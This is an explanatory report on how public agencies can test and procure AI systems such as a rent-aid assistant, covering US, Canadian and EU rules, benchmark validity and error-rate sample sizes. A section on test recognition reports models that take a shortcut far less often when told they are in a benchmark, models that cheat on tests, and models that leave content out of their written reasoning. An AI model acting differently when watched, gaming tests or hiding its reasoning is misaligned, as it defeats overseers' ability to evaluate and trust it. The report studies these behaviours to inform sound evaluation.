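OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) requires agencies to test the products on offer, "to the greatest extent practicable", before choosing one. OMB also encourages them to see demonstrations in conditions close to real use. The memo applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that agencies have extended since then.

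The most valuable rule for a buyer is that an agency evaluating a system independently must use test data it has defined itself. The data should be as close as possible to the real cases and inaccessible to the vendor, because a vendor that has seen it can tune its product to it, deliberately or not. The option in M-25-21 to give the vendor test data is in tension with this rule. The county could follow both by withholding the answers, as a bank can in a back-test, and using new applications for the next test.

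The contract has to let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter, and it has to describe how the vendor tests the system. OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to meet a performance standard before releasing a new version, and to restore the old version if the new one falls short. Agencies can also tie payment to performance.

The right to end a contract is of little use if switching vendors would be too expensive or disruptive. OMB therefore requires terms that reduce dependence on one vendor, such as clear pricing and the ability to move data elsewhere. If the county's rent-aid records existed only in the vendor's format, ending the contract could stop payments to every household, and the vendor would know that the county was unlikely to risk it.

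#### M-26-04: documents about language models

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), issued in December 2025, added a requirement that language models bought by agencies be truthful and politically neutral. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

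An agency must request four things from the vendor: an acceptable use policy; a summary of the model, system or data, often called a model card; user guides; and a way to report outputs that violate the two principles. A model card often includes benchmark scores, but a county could receive all four items and still have no estimate of how often the assistant denies eligible households.

Agencies can ask for more, such as accuracy tests on ambiguous questions, the standing instructions given to the model, and any changes the vendor made to another company's model. OMB acknowledges that what a reseller can provide depends on whether the original developer is willing to cooperate. It also tells agencies to write the relevant requirements into the contract as conditions of payment, so that they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

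### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the M-25-21 safeguards to their high-impact systems or stop using them. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

The Department of Veterans Affairs reported the most high-impact uses, 215 of the government's 445, according to GovExec (2026). FedScoop found that the department had filled in the required information for all 90 in operation, and had retired four others or moved them back to development. The Labor Department said it had paused or stopped every system that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining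 systems. Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security and Health and Human Services neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information. When an entry is missing, an outsider has no way to tell whether anyone did the test.

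Agencies published very few waivers. FedScoop described only one in use, at the Energy Department, which had waived the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. But the department also listed the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

The low count is not very reassuring, because an agency can avoid the safeguards more easily by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), AI Analytics' independent reconstruction of the government's list, counts 110 systems that fell into a presumed high-impact category but that agencies declared were not high-impact, about one for every four on the high-impact list. Some of these decisions are surely right. For example, the Energy Department reclassified two general office assistants around the deadline, and these affect few people's rights. But Brookings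 found nine Justice Department law enforcement uses among 32 systems that agencies had downgraded since 2024. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency justified the change by saying that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

More exceptions may follow. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office thinks AI used to help evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact. In October, FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security had allowed its chief AI officer to waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain uses.

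### The new federal contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many federal agencies buy from. Its standard clause for language models took effect on 19 October 2026, and the GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of contracts in November. Formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change.

Vendors' objections shaped the clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two drafts. The March draft would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their models were truthful and neutral, while the June draft would have required them to ensure it. The final wording, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), calls for "reasonable efforts" to design and train the model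 to prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty.

This sentence promises only reasonable effort, which is weaker than promising results. If the assistant wrongly denied 2,000 households, an agency relying on the sentence would have to show that the vendor hadn't tried reasonably hard. An agency that wants a maximum error rate has to specify one elsewhere in the contract.

The government can still run its own automated tests for truthfulness and safety, and suspend use of the model at any time. A contractor must report within seven days any change that materially reduces the truthfulness of the model's outputs or its performance. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. An ordinary customer, by contrast, often has to accept the vendor's standard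 terms.

Under the clause, there is also a limit on what the government can recover. If the government ends an order because the contractor is at fault, the contractor pays at most 25% of the order's value towards the cost of shutting the system down, or $100,000 on a $400,000 order. None of that payment goes to people the system treated wrongly.

### Outside review in Canada and supplier duties in Europe

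Canada's Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees federal spending, requires more outside review. Under its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, first issued in 2019, a department answers a questionnaire about its planned system, the data and the decision. The score places the system at one of four levels, from Level I, where the effects are brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are irreversible and perpetual. A system that decides rent aid might well reach Level III, because an eviction is hard to reverse.

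A Level I system needs no peer review. At Levels II and III the department must consult at least one qualified expert, and at Level IV at least two. The experts can come from universities, other public bodies, non-profit groups or a specialist contractor. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes live. At Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision.

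When a department buys a proprietary system, the Treasury Board also requires the government to keep the right to access and test it if an audit, investigation or court case makes this necessary. Departments score their own projects, and a lower score can spare them a review, much as American agencies can benefit from deciding that a system isn't high-impact. But the Canadian departments have to publish their assessments, so outsiders can challenge the scores.

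The EU's AI Act places most of the duties on the supplier. A company that sells a "high-risk" system, such as one that decides eligibility for essential public benefits, must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep detailed technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, which the instructions for use must state. An amendment postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses like benefits, hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

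For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the supplier checks its own compliance, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. No outside body has to examine the system first, except for some biometric systems. A public body that uses the system must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights.

The Act can also make the buyer of a general-purpose model the legal provider of a high-risk system. This could happen to a city that used an ordinary chatbot to decide benefit claims. The city would then have all the supplier's duties, including producing technical documentation that it probably couldn't write.

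The table lists what a buyer would have in its files under each set of rules:

| Rules | Documents the buyer holds | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|
| OMB, M-25-21 | Test results and a signed impact assessment | A reviewer inside the agency |
| OMB, M-25-22 | Results on the agency's own data, and a contract describing the vendor's tests | The agency, or the vendor with the agency monitoring |
| OMB, M-26-04 | Use policy, model card and user guides | No independent check required |
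| GSA clause | Contractor's records of compliance | The contractor, though the government may run tests |
| Canadian directive | Published impact assessment, plus a peer review from Level II upwards | The department, then the outside experts |
| EU AI Act | Instructions with stated accuracy, and the buyer's own rights assessment | Usually the supplier for its claims, and the buyer for the assessment |

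The second row is probably the most useful to a sceptical buyer, because the agency tests the actual product on cases like its own. The Canadian peer review adds independence, but an expert who only reads the design documents might miss an error that 20 test cases would reveal.

### Whether buying power can replace regulation

Some people argue that governments don't need to regulate AI vendors closely because they can refuse to buy bad products. If enough agencies demand proof of reliability, vendors will have to produce it, and private buyers will benefit too. The argument has some merit, since the GSA got vendors to accept government testing and immediate suspension, terms that a single county would struggle to obtain.

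But even the federal government had to soften its demands on accuracy, and it often lacks the people to use the powers it has. Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the AI systems in operation for which agencies disclosed the origin. Since the start of 2025, the government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. An agency can't use a right to test a system every quarter if nobody there can design the test. Staff shortages also weaken other safeguards. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an Agriculture Department technology official described keeping a human in the loop as "untenable" because of cuts.

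Local governments have less expertise and leverage. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities. They found that decades-old purchasing rules and habits largely determined which tools cities bought and who had a say. Some AI never went through a competitive purchase, for example because it cost too little to trigger one or came as a new feature of software the city already used. The city may then never write a requirement or run an acceptance test. The federal rules have a similar gap, since OMB excludes AI embedded in common commercial products such as word processors.

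The bigger problem is that the buyer and the people affected can want different things. Michigan's agency collected penalties from people it had wrongly accused, so a more powerful buyer would not necessarily have demanded a fairer system. Applicants are not parties to the contract and usually can't enforce it. They can't rely on M-25-21 either, because OMB states that it creates no rights for the public. Claimants in Michigan had to sue over their constitutional rights.

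Pressure from buyers can strengthen regulation, but it is a poor substitute for it when the people harmed are not the buyers. It works best when the buyer is also harmed by the system's errors, as a bank is when its credit model approves bad loans.

Small buyers can gain some leverage by acting together. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José launched in 2023, offers public agencies model contract terms and a standard fact sheet for vendors to complete. The completed fact sheet is only the vendor's account of its product. A group of counties with similar rent-aid rules could go further by pooling a few thousand old applications, having experts decide them again, and paying an independent team to test every vendor's assistant on them.

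## Which of these proofs hold for a general-purpose model

Employers, device makers, banks and public agencies mostly worked out their methods on tools that did one job each. The methods depend on six premises, which nobody needed to spell out for an arithmetic test or a points formula:

| Premise | Where a regime relies on it |
|---|---|
| The task is bounded | The FDA judges a device against a stated intended use |
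| The tool stays the same | IDx-DR's maker froze the software before the trial |
| Test cases resemble real ones | An employer that borrows a study must show that both jobs involve the same major work |
| Somebody can observe the outcomes | A bank counts defaults and compares them with the predictions |
| An independent expert can challenge the tool | Bank regulators want validators who can get a model changed |
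| Users resemble those in the test | Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs in the IDx-DR trial |

The premises about change and users can fail after a sound test, if the vendor updates the tool or untrained people start using it. The other four determine whether the test was sound. Some of them fail for a general-purpose model on its own, but a vendor can often fix this by narrowing what the deployed system does.

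### A bounded task

If the county decided rent aid with a formula based on ten yes-or-no questions, a tester could try all 1,024 possible sets of answers. But the rent-aid assistant reads letters, payslips and photographed leases, and nobody can list every letter a tenant might write. The FDA has the same problem with medical chatbots.

The vendor can still bound the output by splitting the work as UpDoc does, so that the assistant only extracts facts and ordinary code applies the county's rules. Each extracted fact is right or wrong, so a tester can count the mistakes. The vendor could also send an application to a caseworker whenever a document is missing or in an unfamiliar format. Innolitics similarly advised device makers in 2024 to constrain inputs and outputs so that users can't turn a medical device into ChatGPT.

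Narrowing makes the assistant less useful. Buyers often choose a general-purpose model because it can handle unusual cases, such as a tenant whom three employers pay in cash. If the assistant has to pass those cases to staff, the county can test it properly, but people still do most of the hard work. Narrowing the output also doesn't limit which documents the assistant receives, so a tester still has to choose a sample, which may miss the kind that causes trouble.

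### Licensing AI as if it were a doctor

A doctor's task isn't bounded either. No examiner can test a medical student on every patient she will meet, so licensing boards set exams, require supervised practice, and then let her treat cases the exams didn't cover. Several research groups want to qualify medical AI in a similar way, and the FDA cited their work in its August discussion paper.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published one such plan, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman illustrated it for Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, with the example of an AI model giving primary care at a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The model would first have to match or beat the median human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and take any relevant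 specialist exams. It would then work under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does, while clinicians reviewed its cases over a set number of patients. If it performed well enough, it would get a licence for a defined range of tasks at that clinic, which might include taking patients' medical histories and suggesting next steps. A clinician would still have to be involved in any prescription. The licence would expire after a year or two unless the authorities renewed it.

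Bressman and three co-authors had made a similar proposal in November 2025, which Penn LDI summarises in a table. In their version, each hospital would also decide which licensed functions to allow on its premises, and a public database would list models that regulators had disciplined.

Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal argue that medical device rules are "ill equipped" for generative AI, and that checking every possible interaction before a product goes on sale isn't feasible. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, notes that Patel directs digital health regulation strategy at Google, which has an interest in how regulators treat such tools. Oscar Freyer and colleagues in Dresden are more cautious. They treat clinician-style qualification as a long-term option, according to TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025). In the medium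 term, they prefer voluntary approval routes that rely on data from real use, with the usual route as a fallback if a device performs badly.

The case for licensing is serious. Some rural patients wait weeks or drive for hours to see a doctor, so an AI worse than a good doctor could still be much better than what they have now. Bergman argues that helping existing clinicians work faster cannot make up a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians. The plan also requires more than an exam. Employers similarly give new caseworkers a test, a probationary period and then gradually less supervision, and few people think this is reckless.

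### What an exam score shows

A medical exam samples a small part of a doctor's work, but examiners can draw wider conclusions from the score because human abilities tend to occur together in familiar ways. A candidate who can choose the right drug for a rare kidney disease can almost certainly read a date, notice that a file belongs to a different patient, and remember what a patient told her two minutes ago, so the examiners don't need to check these things. She has also spent years in medical school, where somebody would probably have noticed if she couldn't do them.

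With a model, a buyer can't take the easy abilities for granted. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its authors choose numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A teenager who solves an AIME problem could solve it again with uglier numbers and more time, but a model's success on the original doesn't show that it could. Similarly, many of the agents that the Princeton group tested gave different results when the researchers only reworded the instructions. An early version of ChatGPT reached the pass mark in the US medical licensing exam in 2023, according to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), but it would have been a mistake to conclude that it could run a clinic. (Bergman's threshold, the median score, is harder to reach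 than a pass.)

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check how far different abilities go together. They grouped the benchmarks by what they were supposed to measure, such as reasoning or knowledge. Rankings on benchmarks of ability tended to agree about as well across these groups as within them. If reasoning and knowledge are distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't.

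This gives the licensing analogy some support, since a model that outscores other models on one academic test will probably outscore them on other tests too. But while a ranking could help the county choose between two models, it wouldn't show whether the better one reads leases accurately enough.

The results for safety benchmarks weaken the analogy further. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently, so a licensing board that relied on one of them might have licensed a different model if it had picked another. Two teams can reasonably define "safety" differently, so this doesn't prove that the benchmarks are invalid, but a buyer has to find out which definition the tester used.

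BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, often provides the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. But Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than those on other bias benchmarks. If the rent-aid vendor cites a good BBQ score as proof that the assistant treats all applicants alike, the score may only show that the underlying model is good at reasoning.

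Hiring psychologists would call this a failure of construct validity, and it seems to be a common risk. Bean's team had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences:

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78% |
| A definition that is also widely agreed | about 41% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53% |
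| A comparison with human performance | 32% |
| At least some test items chosen at random | 17% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The second row combines two of the review's figures. Of the benchmarks that gave a definition, 47.8% defined something whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness". The review covers papers published up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. Even so, about two-thirds of the benchmarks had no human comparison, so the county could not have used those to decide whether a model was better than its staff, even if the questions had been about rent aid.

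The licensing plan could still work with a poor exam, because the supervised period tests the actual product on actual patients. But supervision would then have to supply nearly all of the evidence, and supervising a model differs from supervising a young doctor. A doctor's odd blind spot harms only her own patients, whereas a model with the same blind spot could be working in hundreds of clinics. A careless doctor can lose her livelihood, but a model has nothing to lose, even though suspending its licence costs its developer money. The supervisors may also be short of time. Chevon Rariy, an FDA adviser, told Craven that clinicians are already "burnt-out and stretched thin" and cannot realistically audit every output.

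Bergman himself calls local validation "nonnegotiable" and gives Epic's sepsis model as the reason, so a hospital would need results from its own patients even under the licensing plan. For other buyers, the most useful part of the analogy is probably the sequence of supervised work, a limited scope and a licence that expires. They should use the exam mainly to rule products out, because passing it is fairly weak evidence of reliability. A model that fails a test of the county's eligibility rules, for example, shouldn't get a trial.

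### Test cases that resemble real ones

Benchmark questions can be tidier than real work, and the model may have already seen them. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Bean and colleagues think it is likely even when developers act in good faith. They add that a popular benchmark can become misleading even without contamination, because developers keep the training methods that raise its score.

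The review uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example. Models scored significantly lower when researchers tested them on new problems of the same kind, probably because the models had already seen some of the originals. According to Innolitics, the FDA's August paper names this contamination as a weakness of public benchmarks, along with saturation, where most models score so highly that the benchmark no longer tells them apart.

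A high score on a public benchmark can therefore reflect skill, memorization or both, and a buyer usually can't tell how much of each. The county can avoid most of this problem by testing on a few hundred of last month's applications, which no developer could have included in a model released before then.

#### When a model recognises the test

A more recent problem is that models can often tell that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines new models before release, describes one such test in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a check on whether it behaves as intended. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from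 almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters to a buyer only if it changes what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When the instructions began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same sentence made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but on these figures an obvious test would have made Fable 5.2 look dishonest about a fifth as often as it was.

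A larger comparison at OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the test's purpose raised or lowered its score substantially, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

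The error can go either way and may change between versions of the same product, so a buyer can't apply a standard correction, such as taking ten points off every test score. How much this matters for the county depends on what the assistant does. If it only copies the income from a payslip, it has little scope to behave differently when it recognises a test. An agent that has to check every lease against a property register could mark leases as checked without looking them up, and might do so less often during a test.

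Tests of ability can mislead in a related way, because models sometimes cheat on them. AISI has caught models doing this, and treats its count as a minimum because its monitoring may miss some cases. Cheating can look like success, so the county should have somebody inspect a sample of the assistant's correct answers as well as its mistakes.

Shadow deployment solves much of the recognition problem, because the applications are real and arrive in the usual way. OpenAI has started directly tracking the gap between tests and real use, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during deployment alongside fixed tests. But buyers will find few published results of this kind. *AI agents in clinical practice*, a survey of medical research, found that most of the evidence still comes from narrow benchmarks and that there is little real-world use or monitoring.

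### Tests that no job candidate could sit

A buyer can test a model far more thoroughly than a person, by having it decide thousands of old cases and then rerunning each one with a single detail changed. A candidate for a caseworker's job might decide ten old applications before getting tired, and would remember them if the county gave her the same ten again.

Suppose the county runs each of 1,000 applications five times: twice unchanged, once with the documents in a different order, once with the tenant's letter reworded, and once with a different name on the file. If 5 decisions change between the two identical runs, that is roughly how much the assistant varies by chance. If 20 change when only the name is different, the name probably accounts for about 15 of them. Researchers testing whether human officials discriminate by name have to send matched applications to different people and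 compare averages, because an official who has already seen a file can't judge it afresh.

People also behave differently when they know somebody is judging them. Employers use probation partly because candidates are on their best behaviour at interviews. So a model's ability to recognise a test doesn't always make evidence about models worse than evidence about people. If the task is narrow, the applications are recent and experts have settled the right answers, the county could learn more about its assistant than it knows about any of its caseworkers.

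To replay a decision exactly, the tester needs the same version of the model, the same settings and the same documents, and a vendor may not keep the old version available. Repetition also can't make up for a bad sample, so ten thousand runs on typed letters won't show how the assistant reads handwriting.

### Outcomes that somebody can observe

Whether anyone can observe the outcome depends mostly on the decision, not the tool. A borrower repays or defaults whichever model approved the loan, and experts can decide a rent-aid application again. So a general-purpose model can meet this premise if its vendor makes it give a definite answer. A bank can back-test a risk grade or a predicted 8% chance of default, but not a paragraph that calls an applicant "broadly creditworthy, with some concerns".

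Language models create one new difficulty for back-tests, because a model may have learned the outcomes in training. Suppose a bank tests a model on business loans from 2023, and the model's training text includes material from as late as 2025. News reports in that text may mention which of the businesses closed. The bank can remove the repayment records from the files, but it can't remove what the model has already learned. Deleting the businesses' names helps only if the other details don't identify them.

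The safest fix is to test the model on loans made after its training text ends and wait for the outcomes. Because defaults are measured over a year, the bank would have to wait at least that long, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. The county has less reason to worry, because the press rarely reports who was eligible for rent aid.

### An expert who can challenge the tool

An independent expert can test a language model's outputs as well as any other system's, but examining its design is much harder. The FDA's August paper lists "limited visibility" into other companies' models among the risks of generative AI devices, according to RAPS. The agency has suggested that model developers could confidentially give it details of their training data and known failures in health care, and that device makers could then refer to those details in their applications. It also asks what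 would persuade developers to take part, since it sees "limited incentive to disclose".

Full access might not solve the problem, because even an expert can't read a language model line by line like a points formula. A buyer can therefore get effective challenge on a general-purpose model's results, but not yet on what banks call conceptual soundness. Narrowing the system helps here too, because the expert can read the ordinary code that applies the rules.

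#### Stated reasons

Another option is to ask the model to explain its answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a validator could read it for mistakes. This works only if the text includes the reasoning that produced the answer.

Recent evidence makes that less safe to assume. AISI had models answer mathematics problems without written working. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models could solve would take the student about 6 minutes. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to do so over very long texts. AISI gives no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill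 and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

None of this shows that a typical explanation is false. But deciding a rent-aid application is much easier than 40 minutes of competition mathematics, so a current model could plausibly reach the decision without writing down the steps that mattered. A buyer should treat the explanation as a claim to check, because how well it reads is hardly evidence that it is accurate.

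How much this matters depends on what the buyer needs the reason for. Suppose the county's income limit is $4,000 a month and the assistant denies an application, giving the household's income of $5,200 as the reason. If a caseworker checks the payslips and they show $5,200, the denial is correct under the county's rules, however the model reached it. A lender is in a harder position because Regulation B requires it to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and a reason can be true of the applicant without having played any part in the decision.

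If the stated reason is low income, the lender can test it by copying the file, raising the income to that of comfortably approved applicants, and running the case again. If the system still refuses, low income can't be the whole explanation. If it approves, income mattered for this applicant, though changing some other detail might also have reversed the decision. The lender can repeat this check on several hundred refusals to learn how often the reasons in its notices fail this test, which it can't learn by reading the explanations.

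## How many test cases a claimed error rate needs

Suppose the rent-aid vendor claims that its assistant gets fewer than 1% of applications wrong, and the county tests it on 100 applications without finding a mistake. This result is fairly weak evidence for the claim, because an assistant that got exactly 1% wrong would still make no mistakes on 100 applications 37% of the time.

### A test with no errors

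An assistant with error rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting all *n* independent applications right. For an error-free test to give the county 95% confidence that the assistant's error rate is below *p*, that chance must be at most 5%. This means (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

| Claimed error rate | Applications the assistant must decide without an error |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 |
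| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

The county receives only 20,000 applications a year, so it could not check the last claim on a single year's cases.

If a system handles a number of test cases, all without errors, dividing 3 by that number gives a quick estimate of the 95% upper limit on its error rate. This "rule of three" works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* applies it to a study of 1,250 patients who took a painkiller. If none had liver trouble, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 in 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases even if the drug caused none, so they added a comparison group.

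The formula assumes that the test cases are independent, so running 30 applications ten times each does not count as 300 cases. It also assumes that the test cases resemble the county's real ones.

The county also has to decide what the 1% refers to. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says that a claim of dependability must be explicit to be useful, since no system is dependable in every respect. If the county cares about wrong denials, all 299 applications must come from eligible households. With its usual mix of eligible and ineligible applicants, the county would have to draw about 500 applications at random to get that many.

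### A test with some errors

Insisting on a perfect score is hard on good products. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the claim, would still slip at least once in 299 applications about a quarter of the time. The county can allow some errors if it runs a longer test:

| Errors allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Highest passing error rate in the test | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
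|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% | about 4,740 |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39% | about 7,750 |
| 10 | 1,693 | 0.59% | about 16,960 |

The county should choose a row before the test begins. An assistant that gets 1% of cases wrong has only a 5% chance of passing the 299-case test. If its vendor runs the test 14 times on fresh cases and reports only the best result, the chance of reporting a pass rises to about 50%.

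A vendor might also fix the fault after an error and start again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work showing that it is more cautious to count the failure and assume that the fix changed nothing. If the assistant fails on its 50th application, the table then requires 473 cases in all, or 423 more, instead of a fresh 299. (By the table's arithmetic, restarting is stricter if the first error comes after case 174.)

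*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares what different results reveal in a test of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known safety benchmark. A model with a 0.5% failure rate is about seven times as likely as one with a 1% rate to fail exactly once, so a single failure isn't always bad news, since here it favours the lower rate. But the same test can barely distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. If an official thought those two rates equally likely, 520 results without a failure would lower the chance of the higher one only from 50% to about 44%.

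### Comparing the assistant with the staff

The county's staff wrongly deny 5% of eligible households. If the assistant's true rate is 3%, switching to it would prevent 240 wrongful denials a year. The county would need about 1,500 eligible cases decided by the staff and another 1,500 decided by the assistant to detect that difference. These sample sizes assume a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, so the test would miss the improvement one time in five. If the assistant's true rate were 4%, the county would need about 6,700 cases in each group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

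The county can save work by giving the staff and the assistant the same cases. If both got the same 2% of cases wrong, about 780 eligible cases would be enough, because shared mistakes cancel out of the comparison.

Vendors with small tests sometimes report "no significant difference" from human performance. With 200 eligible cases in each group, a test would find no significant difference about half the time even if the assistant wrongly denied 10%, twice the staff's rate. A buyer who wants proof that a tool is no worse than its staff should first agree on how much higher an error rate would be acceptable. If both rates are really 5%, the county would need about 5,900 eligible cases in each group to show that the assistant's rate is less than one percentage point higher than the staff's.

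Averages can also hide a problem in a small group. Suppose 4% of applicants write in a particular language. To show an error rate below 1% for them, the county needs 299 of their applications decided without a mistake, which would take a random sample of about 7,500 applications. For wrong denials alone, it would take about 12,500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that in drug-safety research, the rule of three likewise applies separately to each age or gender group.

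The county can avoid the huge sample by deliberately selecting applications from that group. It receives about 800 of them a year, so testing 299 is feasible. It would then have to weight the results before calculating an overall error rate, and it couldn't use this approach for dozens of small groups.

### How often a fraud flag is right

Suppose the vendor adds a fraud detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 2% of the 20,000 applications are fraudulent. The detector catches 360 of the 400 fraudulent applications. It also flags 5% of the 19,600 honest ones, or 980. Only 27% of its 1,340 flags are correct.

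As with IDx-DR's referrals, this share falls as the thing being detected gets rarer, even though the detector stays the same:

| Share of cases that are fraudulent | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 0.5% | 8% |

A vendor that tests on equal numbers of honest and fraudulent files can truthfully report that 95% of its flags were right. The buyer should ask for sensitivity and specificity, then use its own fraud rate to recalculate the share of flags that would be right. Overall accuracy doesn't help here, because a detector that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate, compared with about 95% for this one.

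For nine flags in ten to be right at a 2% fraud rate, specificity would have to be about 99.8%. Showing that takes roughly 1,500 honest applications without one false flag. Having only 27% of flags right may be good enough if a flag just sends the file to an investigator, but it clearly isn't if a flag stops a family's rent payment.

### Running the same case again

Suppose the assistant rechecks each household's file every month and decides one household's case correctly in 95% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that it decides correctly five months in a row is 0.95⁵, or 77%. So even if the household's circumstances don't change, it has nearly a one in four chance of at least one wrong decision in those five months.

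But repeated runs are often not independent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves every time, sometimes, or never. If the same 5% of households got a wrong decision every time, the other 95% would get five correct decisions.

Real systems show both patterns. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at multi-stage analytical tasks. On one class of tasks, 11 of 13 agents never got every decision right on all three attempts, and the failures recurred across attempts. On another class, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded all three times or failed all three times.

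Taking the majority answer from five runs would raise accuracy from 95% to about 99.9% if mistakes were independent between runs, but it wouldn't help with an application that the assistant misreads every time. The county could rerun its test cases to find out which kind of mistake it has, and send files with conflicting answers to a caseworker.

### What the tool has to beat

A sample size means little until the buyer has chosen a comparator. People argue for three.

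The first is current practice. If the county rejects the assistant, households get the staff's decisions, so an assistant that makes fewer mistakes prevents harm even if it is far from perfect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make a similar argument about robotic surgery. Human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk, and might operate where surgeons cannot. The weakness of this standard is that it is low wherever the current decisions are bad. In Michigan, 44% of the fraud findings with some human involvement were wrong, so a system that got 30% wrong would have been an improvement.

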